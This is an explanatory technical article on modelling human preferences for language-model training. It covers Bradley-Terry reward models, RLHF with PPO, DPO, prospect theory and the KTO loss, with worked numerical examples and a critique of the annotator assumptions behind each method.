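# Modelling human preferences for training language models: inconsistency and context effects in human judgments

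## How human judgments become a training objective

A language model is first a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that predicts text well does not necessarily answer well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception held by half the population, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Developers therefore train the model further, partly on people's judgments. An annotator reads some of the model's outputs and marks which are better, and an algorithm then makes outputs like the better ones more probable. The best-known family of methods for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, date its rise to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following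 model from OpenAI, and say it was also used to train GPT-4 and Claude.

Any such method needs an assumption about how a recorded judgment relates to what the person values. The common assumption is that each output has some fixed worth to people, that annotators report this worth with random error, and that the error averages out with enough data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), surveying RLHF as statisticians, describe the feedback as noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous, and connect reward learning to the estimation of a hidden utility. Psychologists and behavioural economists, however, have long held that many inconsistencies in human choice follow patterns, and patterned errors do not average out. The subject here is whether and how language model training should account for those patterns, which requires some theory from both statistics and the study of human choice.

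### From one choice to a trained policy

Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe to reheat cooked rice?" and the model produces two outputs. Output A says in two sentences that it is safe if the rice went into the fridge soon after cooking, because bacteria multiply in rice left out warm. Output B is long and friendly, offers a recipe for fried rice, and omits the warning. The annotator picks A. The dataset records the prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, but not the annotator's reasons or the strength of the preference.

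Both outputs normally come from a model that has already been trained on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers use comparisons for further training because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and first served to rank competitors from the results of their matches, turns the choice into evidence about a number. That number is the reward $r(x,y)$, which stands for how good output $y$ is as a response to prompt $x$. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

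$$p(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With equal rewards the chance is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and no particular reward marks the line between a good answer and a bad one.

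*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes an annotator who would behave this way. Every output has a fixed true utility. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each output and picks whichever total is higher. If the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the formula above follows exactly. (A normal distribution gives an older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.) Sun and colleagues use the word "bias", but the distribution of the difference is the same for every pair of outputs and centres on zero. Such an annotator often makes mistakes but does not systematically favour longer answers or whichever answer came first on the screen.

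The next step is to learn the rewards. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that gives out a single number, and adjust the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the dataset. Say the untrained reward model gives A 0.2 and B 0.7. It then puts the chance of the choice that the annotator actually made at 38%, and the loss on this example is 0.97. Training pushes A's reward up and B's down. Once A leads by 1, the loss has fallen to 0.31.

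Sun and colleagues contrast the model's use in reward modelling with its use in chatbot leaderboards. One leaderboard compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, an output is typically compared with one other output, once, which gives very little information about its reward. The network can only assign it a sensible reward by also using other annotators' judgments of similar outputs to other prompts. The learned reward is therefore a regression over many people's judgments and doesn't represent any one person's utility. If most annotators are biased towards long, friendly answers, the fitted reward will include that bias, because nothing in the loss separates a shared bias from a shared value.

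The last stage trains the policy, the language model itself. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. To compute it, we sample outputs from the current policy, divide each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence.

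In practice, the policy generates an output, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio from the score. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then raises the probability of outputs with high penalized scores. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and an unconstrained policy would drift toward text where the scores are unreliable. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

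A toy case shows how much hangs on $\beta$. Imagine that A and B are the only possible outputs, that the reference model produces A 20% of the time, and that A's reward is higher by 1. The best policy under the objective has an exact form, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

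With $\beta = 1$, the policy produces A about 40% of the time, still less often than B, although annotators prefer A. With $\beta = 0.25$ and the same annotator judgments, it produces A 93% of the time.

### How DPO removes the reward model

The same formula is the starting point for Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 as a simpler route to the same optimum. The term $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over every output the model could possibly write, and for real text computing it is hopelessly expensive. But one can turn the formula round and solve for the reward:

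$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can supply, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\big], \qquad h_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

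where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the values of $h$ for the winner and the loser. Each output now has an implied reward: $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does. At the start of training the two models are identical, every implied reward is zero, and the predicted chance of every recorded choice is 50%. Each update then raises the probability of A relative to B, and it does so most strongly where the implied rewards have the pair in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

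With $\beta = 0.1$, the 73% preference from the earlier example corresponds to a shift of about 22,000-fold in the odds of A against B. Small changes in token probabilities can produce a shift this large over a whole passage, because the passage's probability is the product of hundreds of them.

DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy need not generate text during training. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. However, both methods make the same assumption about how annotators choose, because the DPO loss and the reward model's loss both use the Bradley-Terry formula. If a dataset fits that formula badly, both methods will model it badly.

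### What the pipeline takes for granted about the annotator

This approach assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An annotator who ranks a brief answer above a detailed one, and the detailed one above a chatty one, must rank the brief answer above the chatty one. No set of rewards in the Bradley-Terry model can represent a cycle, in which A is usually preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The model also constrains how strong the preferences are, because differences in reward add up. If the first two preferences each hold 73% of the time, the third must hold 88% of the time.

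Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. If annotators choose a brief answer twice as often as a detailed one, they must still choose it twice as often as that detailed answer when a second detailed answer is added. This requirement comes from writing the reward as $r(x,y)$, a function of the prompt and one output, which leaves no way to represent the other outputs on offer.

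Economists illustrate the problem with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) using the red bus and blue bus puzzle. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. IIA requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, and since the two buses are interchangeable, each option gets a third of the trips. In reality, hardly anyone would give up the car because a blue bus was added. Outputs from a single language model often include similar near-duplicates. Stanford's *Conclusion* to its textbook on learning from human preferences calls IIA the key assumption of the Bradley-Terry model and treats the bus problem as a practical difficulty. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that, because of this assumption, existing algorithms can reward responses that go against people's preferences.

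Procedure invariance is the requirement that a person's preference ordering stay the same however one asks for it. An annotator who picks the short rice answer over the long one in a side-by-side comparison must not give the long one more stars when each appears alone. No formula above contains this requirement, but the pipeline depends on it because the reward model learns from side-by-side choices and then scores outputs one at a time, as if the annotators had rated them that way. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) defines a related requirement, description invariance, under which equivalent formulations of a problem must give the same order of preference. It concerns the wording of the options rather than the form of the response.

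Psychologists have recorded people breaking all three requirements, and Raheja and Pochhi say flatly that real preferences violate the assumptions of Bradley-Terry. The method may still be useful, since engineers often use false assumptions, and a ranking that is right for most pairs may be good enough.

The policy stage also assumes that maximising the average of a single reward captures people's preferences. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's choices among gambles amount to maximising the average of a single utility if their preferences meet four conditions. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must be transitive. Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that no probability could offset it. Independence requires that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles does not change which one the person prefers. The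 RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a set of slides accompanying Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), presents this theorem as the justification for fitting a scalar reward, but adds that "essentially none" of the conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions, which a scalar reward reduces to one.

This is slightly too strong for ranking two answers, since a finite ranking needs only the first two conditions. The theorem matters when the objective takes an average. A policy that gives an excellent answer nine times in ten and a dreadful one the tenth time is in effect a gamble, and the RLHF objective values it at its mean reward. This follows expected utility theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed to be a poor description of how people choose.

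### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman ran one of their tests at a workshop for 156 money managers. The payments were hypothetical and depended on the difference between the Dow Jones index's close that day and its close the next day. In the first problem, one option paid a certain 25,000 dollars. The other paid 25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and 75,000 if it rose by more than 35. Of the managers, 68% chose the certain money. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the difference was below 30 points, and 77% chose the option that could pay 75,000. The change removed the same 25,000 dollar payment from both options, so switching from the first option to the second violates independence, but 53% of the managers switched this way.

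Prospect theory, their account of choices like these, makes two changes to expected utility theory. It assumes that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often the status quo, rather than total wealth. It also assumes that they weight outcomes by something other than probability.

The first change gives the value function. For a gain or loss of $z$ dollars from the reference point, it is

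$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls curvature. When $\alpha$ is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before, for losses as well as gains. The multiplier $\lambda$ controls loss aversion, the greater sensitivity to a loss than to a gain of the same size. To estimate both, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. On a computer, the students compared each gamble with a series of sure amounts, choosing one or the other each time. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

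Under the formula, a gain of 100 dollars has a value of $100^{0.88}$, about 57.5, and a loss of 100 dollars has a value of $-2.25 \times 57.5$, about −129.5. A coin toss between the two has an expected payoff of zero dollars, but if each outcome gets a weight of one half, its value is $(57.5 - 129.5)/2 = -36$, so someone with these parameters refuses it.

When asked directly, the students wanted a median prize of 202 dollars before they would risk losing 100 dollars on a coin toss. Solving the formula with the median parameters gives about 251 dollars. This difference is a reason for caution about the famous 2.25, which summarises one curve fitted to many different choices by 25 people. Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the qualitative shape of the data than on the estimates.

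The second change gives the probability-weighting function,

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with a median $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 10% chance gets a weight of about 0.19, nearly double, while a 90% chance gets only about 0.71. People overweight the improbable and underweight the likely, and in the middle of the range they respond rather little to changes in the odds. With the weights in place the coin toss comes out at about −35, so the verdict on it stands.

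The curve is visible in the raw answers. The median student's choices implied a cash value of 14 dollars for a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars, which is worth 5 on average, and 78 for a 95% chance, which is worth 95. The students valued a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars like a sure loss of 8, and a 95% chance like a sure loss of 84. So they gambled when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and took the sure option when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of this pattern.

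When a gamble has several outcomes, the 1992 version of the theory applies the weights cumulatively. The weight of a gain is $w$ applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus $w$ applied to the probability of doing better. For losses, the same calculation starts from the worst outcome. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, a player rolls a die and receives the number of dollars shown if it is even, or pays that number if it is odd. The prizes of 6, 4 and 2 dollars are equally likely, but at $\gamma = 0.61$ their weights are about 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08, so the best prize gets more weight than the other two together.

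These patterns held for the group, but individual answers were noisy. When students saw the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between their earlier and later cash values averaged only 0.55, even though the computer had rejected inconsistent answers within each problem. The experiment therefore supports both the view that human judgment is systematically distorted and the view that it reflects a true value plus random error.

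Prospect theory is hard to carry over from the students in its experiments to the annotator comparing two answers about rice. The students saw sums of money and printed probabilities, and they knew where zero was. The annotator sees two pieces of text with no odds attached, and the reward inferred from the choice with the Bradley-Terry model has no fixed zero, so anyone who wants to describe gains and losses must first choose a reference point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless builds a training loss around a value function adapted from prospect theory. Other researchers keep a stable utility with random error around it, give up the single utility, or doubt that the annotator had a preference about the rice answers before being asked. Researchers disagree over which account of the annotator, if any, belongs in the training objective.

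## The case for building prospect theory into the objective

DPO and PPO both score an output relative to a reference level and respond less and less as a good output rises further above that level, though neither method was designed around prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw a resemblance to how people value monetary gains and losses. They attribute part of the two methods' advantage over plain supervised fine-tuning to this resemblance, and they built KTO to test whether a loss deliberately based on prospect theory would do as well or better. *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization* (2019) had already brought cumulative prospect theory into supervised learning and reported that the resulting objective avoided drastic losses for every subgroup in the data.

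Ethayarajh's lecture slides, *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, describe an experiment in which the team ran PPO on existing preference data without a reward model, giving every preferred output a reward of +1 and every rejected output a reward of −1. On models from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, this worked as well as DPO. The result casts doubt on the usual explanation for the success of RLHF, which is that the reward model learns something valuable from the comparisons. The annotators' judgments clearly still mattered, since the dummy rewards encode their choices, but models of these sizes did not need a finely graded reward. The form of the loss is therefore one possible explanation for why the method worked. Another is the set of changes the team made to stabilise PPO, which included never updating the reference model and letting probability ratios range from 0.25 to 4 instead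 of the customary 0.8 to 1.2.

### The parts of a human-aware loss

Ethayarajh and colleagues call the family of losses with this form human-aware losses, or HALOs. The definition begins with the implied reward,

$$r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The logarithms are natural, so their difference, the log-ratio, is measured in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.72, so an output with a log-ratio of 5 nats is about 148 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. The positive factor $l(y)$ rescales the log-ratio. DPO sets it to $\beta$, and KTO sets it to 1.

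A ratio of probabilities is an odd measure of what an output is worth to a person, since annotators don't see it. The formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective justifies its use, because in that formula $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Partway through training, the implied reward is the reward for which the current policy would already be optimal.

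The reference point comes next. Let $Q(y' \mid x)$ be a probability distribution over possible outputs for the same prompt. The reference point is the average implied reward of outputs drawn from $Q$, and subtracting it turns an output's implied reward into a gain or a loss. A value function $v$, which must never decrease, converts that gain or loss into the "human value" of the output. A loss $f$ belongs to the family if one can write it as

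$$f = \mathbb{E}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

The number $a_{x,y}$ sets the direction and weight of each example. It is negative for outputs that training should encourage, because training minimises $f$. It may not depend on the policy or the reference model. The constant $C$ depends only on the dataset.

The definition in Ethayarajh's slides also requires $v$ to be concave above zero, so that each further gain adds no more than the one before. The paper's current proofs rely only on a value function that never decreases. That condition is weak, so the fact that a successful loss meets it explains less about why the loss succeeds.

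To fit DPO into this form, Ethayarajh and colleagues treat the prompt and the rejected output as a single input. In the rice example, the input is the question plus output B, and the output to value is A. The distribution $Q$ puts all its probability on B, so B's implied reward is the reference point. With $l = \beta$, $v(z) = \log \sigma(z)$ and $a = -1$, the pair contributes $-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,A) - r_\theta(x,B)\big)$, which is its DPO loss. On this reading, DPO assumes that the annotator experiences A as a gain or a loss relative to B alone.

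This assumed annotator is loss-averse. If A's implied reward is 2 above B's, the value is 0.57 higher than when the two are level. If it is 2 below, the value is 1.43 lower, so the loss counts about two and a half times as much as the gain. This ratio is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, but it varies with the size of the gap and is only 1.6 at a gap of 1. The curves also differ for losses. For the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the second hundred dollars of a loss hurt less than the first. Under $\log \sigma$, a fall from −2 to −4 lowers the value by another 1.89, which is more than the fall from 0 to −2 did.

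PPO's standard clipped objective also qualifies, although the proof has to treat each token and each update separately. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much better the token is than the policy's average output at that position. When the advantage is positive, the objective rises as the token becomes more probable, until its probability has grown by a set factor, such as 1.2. Beyond that point the value curve is flat, which is an abrupt form of diminishing sensitivity to gains.

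Conditional fine-tuning does not qualify as a human-aware loss. In this method, developers add a "good" or "bad" marker to each output in the training data, train the model to predict the text by ordinary cross-entropy, and later prompt it with the "good" marker. Suppose that the policy and the reference model are the same model. Every implied reward and every reference point is then zero, so the value of a human-aware loss depends only on the data. For DPO, this value is $\log 2$, about 0.69 per pair. The cross-entropy loss still differs from one model to another because it measures how probable each model makes the text, and no choice of $v$ and $Q$ can remove that dependence.

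However, a loss that fails the test can be made to pass by a change that has no effect on training. Suppose a developer subtracts from the cross-entropy loss the same loss computed on the frozen reference model. The new loss passes the test, but the subtracted number never changes during training, so the gradients and the trained model stay the same. We can therefore infer little about how a loss will behave from the fact that it passes. If the theory explains anything, the explanation has to come from the particular reference point and value function.

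### From the Kahneman-Tversky curve to KTO

DPO needs pairs because the rejected output serves as its reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted a loss that could value one output at a time. They began with prospect theory's value function and altered it considerably.

They first replaced the power function with a logistic one, $\sigma(\beta z)$. The power function is awkward for gradient-based training because its slope becomes infinite as $z$ approaches zero, and $z$ is zero for every output at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. The logistic function keeps the general shape, convex for losses and concave for gains, but its slope is finite everywhere. Unlike the power function, it also keeps the value of every gain or loss between 0 and 1.

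In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty. Here it sets how sharply the value curve bends, and Ethayarajh and colleagues describe it as the control for risk aversion. With $\beta = 0.1$, a certain gain of 10 nats has a value of 0.73, while an even chance of 0 or 20 averages 0.69. The order reverses for losses, where a certain loss of 10 has a value of 0.27 and an even chance of 0 or −20 averages 0.31. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve more risk-averse for gains and more risk-seeking for losses. The people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments made similar choices when the odds were moderate.

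KTO changes prospect theory's treatment of loss aversion more than it changes the value curve. Prospect theory multiplies every loss, meaning any outcome below the reference point, by a single $\lambda$. KTO has two weights, $\lambda_D$ for outputs the annotator labelled desirable and $\lambda_U$ for those labelled undesirable, both equal to 1 by default. Each weight depends on the label, so $\lambda_D$ applies to a desirable output on either side of the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the weights correspond directly to the original $\lambda$ only if training ends with all desirable outputs above the reference point and all undesirable ones below.

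That leaves the reference point itself. An annotator who sees a single answer has no rejected alternative to hold it against. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge the answer in relation to everything the model might have written, so they let $Q$ be the policy. The average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs is, by definition, the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$z_0 = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y')\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

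Subtracting the average reward for the prompt also cancels the incomputable term $\beta \log Z(x)$. DPO cancels this term with a second output, which KTO doesn't have.

Putting the pieces together gives the value and the loss:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big]$$

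Here $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two weights applies. Subtracting $v$ from it keeps the loss above zero and has no other effect. The sign flips for undesirable outputs, so their value goes up as the policy makes them less probable.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, both weights are 1, output A has an implied reward of 5, and the reference point is 2. The policy is then about 148 times as likely as the reference model to produce A, and typically about 7 times as likely to produce its own outputs. If the annotator gave A a thumbs-up, its value is $\sigma(0.1 \times 3) = 0.574$ and the loss is 0.426. If the annotator gave it a thumbs-down, the value is 0.426 and the loss is 0.574.

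### How hard each label pulls

Differentiating the loss shows what each example does to the policy. With $z = r_\theta(x,y) - z_0$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[d(y)\,\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1 - \sigma(\beta z)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $d(y)$ is −1 for a desirable output and +1 for an undesirable one. Training moves against the gradient, so it makes desirable outputs more probable and undesirable ones less probable. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)(1 - \sigma(\beta z))$ is the slope of the value curve at $z$, and it determines how hard the example pulls. With the settings of the worked example, it comes out as follows:

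| Implied reward | Value if desirable | Value if undesirable | Pull on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.0090 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.0244 |
| 60 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The pull at an implied reward of 60 is about eighty times weaker than at 5. This makes sense for a desirable output, which the policy has already learned. But the pull weakens by the same factor for an undesirable output. The policy has made that output far more probable and the annotator has rejected it, yet the update barely lowers its probability.

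Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as a possible advantage. Human feedback contains mistakes, and a label that conflicts so sharply with what the policy has learned from the rest of the data may be one of them. DPO does the opposite. If the winner of a pair trails the loser by 58 nats, DPO gives the pair almost its maximum weight, about 330 times what KTO gives a desirable output 58 nats below the reference point. The paper also acknowledges that a hard example may be correct and important, in which case a policy that passes over it will underfit. A lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data may help. Formally, an output's pull on the policy tends to zero as its implied reward goes to plus or minus infinity, provided the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

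KTO's pull on extreme examples fades because its loss uses the logistic function. Tversky and Kahneman's original value curve flattens much more slowly. With their exponent of 0.88, its slope for gains is 0.77 at 3 nats and still 0.54 at 58, so a loss built on that curve would pull on the extreme example with about 70% of the strength it applies to the ordinary one. If ignoring extreme examples helps KTO, the benefit comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues' decision to replace the original curve with the logistic function.

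The training program treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing gradients, so the reference point affects training only by setting where on the curve each example falls. Suppose the policy makes the short rice answer more probable by becoming terser on every prompt. The answer's implied reward rises from 5 to 8, but the policy's other outputs change too, and $z_0$ rises from 2 to 5. The value stays at 0.574, and the example influences the update as strongly as before. If the policy had instead learned something specific to good answers about food safety, $z_0$ would have stayed near 2, the value would have risen, and the example's influence would eventually have faded. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this is how the loss makes the policy learn exactly what makes an output desirable.

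When the weights are 1, the pull is never more than a quarter of $\beta$, so one would expect KTO to need larger steps than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues do recommend a learning rate two to ten times higher than DPO's, and they suggest starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for an implementation in its open-source training library, recommends a lower rate of at most $10^{-6}$ for most models at the default $\beta$ of 0.1.

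### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would mean generating many outputs from the policy at every step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from text that is already in the batch by giving each prompt the wrong answer. In a batch of $m$ examples, the first prompt gets the second output, the second prompt gets the third, and so on, until the last prompt gets the first output. The estimate is the average log-ratio of these mismatched pairs, raised to zero if it is negative:

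$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid x_i)}\right), \qquad j = (i \bmod m) + 1$$

Suppose a batch of four examples contains the rice question, a request for a cover letter, a question about the French Revolution and a Python bug. Each prompt is paired with the next example's response, so the rice question goes with the cover letter, the cover-letter request goes with the history answer, and the last prompt goes with the rice answer. If the four log-ratios are 1.2, −0.4, 3.0 and 0.6, the estimate is their average, 1.1, and all four examples share it. If the average were −0.8, the estimate would be 0, because a true KL divergence cannot be negative.

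Using each prompt's own output would save a pass through the models, but the log-ratios would be unrepresentatively large, because developers have often picked those outputs as clear cases of good or bad answers and training directly changes their probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatched estimate is biased. They add that a person's reference point would be biased too, since people cannot consider everything a model might write and would rely on outputs they had recently judged, whether or not those suited the prompt. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic.

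The comparison is loose. Someone rating answers all afternoon may well carry a standard over from one answer to the next, but that standard would depend on how good the earlier answers were. The estimate depends on how far training has shifted the probability of mismatched replies, such as a cover letter in reply to a question about rice. It therefore roughly measures how much the policy has drifted in general, which is useful for placing examples on the curve but hard to match to anything an annotator has in mind.

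Hugging Face still pairs prompts with mismatched outputs in this way. It recommends at least four examples per step, because fewer give a poor estimate even if the program accumulates many steps before each update. Developers can skip the calculation in one common case. If they have already fine-tuned the model on the same outputs that KTO will treat as desirable, and use the result as the reference model, the estimate soon approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say developers can simply set it to zero. An output then counts as a gain whenever the policy makes it more probable than the reference model does.

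### What comparisons cannot reveal

The theoretical argument for modelling value directly starts from the fact that the Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between rewards. In the rice comparison, the model gives a 73% chance that the annotator picks A whether the rewards for A and B are −2 and −3 or 3 and 2. Both pairs of rewards also lead to the same best policy, because raising both rewards by 5 multiplies the weight of each output by the same factor, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels that factor.

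Suppose the annotator's reference point is zero and values follow a logistic function with $\beta = 1$. In the account with negative rewards, A is worth 0.12 and B 0.05, so the annotator disliked both answers and picked the less bad one. In the other account, A is worth 0.95 and B 0.88, so the annotator would have been happy with either. No number of comparisons between A and B could distinguish these situations.

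The theorem in the current version of the paper generalises the example. For any reward function $r_a$, there is another, $r_b(x,y) = r_a(x,y) + h(x)$, that gives the same Bradley-Terry preferences and the same optimal policy but a different distribution of the values $\sigma(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0(x)))$. The theorem assumes that the value function is logistic and that the reference point $z_0(x)$ is the same for both rewards. An earlier statement of the theorem left out the second assumption.

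The argument depends on that assumption. If the reference point moves up by $h(x)$ along with the rewards, the shift cancels and the values stay the same. KTO's reference point moves this way because it is the average reward of the policy's outputs, so adding 5 to every reward adds 5 to the average. The theorem therefore fits a person who judges answers by an outside standard, such as a cookbook or another chatbot, but not the annotator described in KTO's derivation, who judges an answer against whatever else the model might have written.

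In the lecture slides, Ethayarajh says the result shows that a policy that maximises preference likelihood need not maximise expected human value. That goes further than the theorem, which shows only that preference data do not determine the values and does not compare policies trained with DPO and KTO. The paper claims only that the theorem, like a companion result about contradictory labels, may help explain why KTO does well against DPO, especially with human judges.

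Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels could in principle show where an annotator draws the line between good and bad answers, which comparisons don't. An annotator can reject both rice answers or accept both. But in most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues had only preference datasets, so they labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive and say they made it for simplicity. It makes the better of two dreadful answers a desirable example, so the data used to train with KTO don't record where the annotator draws the line. Hugging Face's implementation automatically converts pairs in the same way when a developer supplies them.

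### Labels without pairs

The practical case for KTO does not depend on the theorem. In *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO*, a post for Contextual AI, Ethayarajh argued that once DPO had simplified training, the remaining bottleneck was data. The few public preference datasets were generic. To learn which of two outputs better judges the state of the Italian economy, a company has to pay a professional or use its employees' time. But every company already has records of single interactions with a good outcome, such as a purchase, or a bad one.

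A user who clicks thumbs-down under the rice answer has given the company everything KTO needs for a training example: a prompt, an output and a label marking the output as desirable or undesirable. To get a DPO example from the same user, the company would have to generate a second answer and ask the user to compare the two. Companies with ratings instead of clicks can label outputs above some score desirable and those below it undesirable, and can give extreme scores more weight.

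Unpaired data are often imbalanced, because users may complain far more often than they praise, or the reverse. To simulate this, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples, leaving most undesirable ones without a counterpart, and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO on the remaining data still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs. In another test, they kept only one output per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, and KTO again did better. These results support the claim that KTO does not depend on pairs, although the labels in both tests still came from comparisons.

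Naturally occurring labels, such as whether a chatbot conversation led to a sale, don't reliably measure the quality of the output. A sale also depends on the price and the customer, and a misleading answer can lead to one. These labels are cheap to collect partly because nobody has judged the output, so there is no evaluator whose perception of gains and losses the loss function could model.

Later uses of KTO have moved further in this direction. In *Step-KTO* (2025), which trains models on mathematical reasoning, a program assigns the outcome label by checking whether the final answer matches the correct one. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends KTO to code, using feedback from running the code. Both keep the logistic value function and the KL reference point. Automated checks have no reference point or loss aversion, so if KTO trains good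 models on their labels, it cannot be because the loss function matches the evaluator's psychology.

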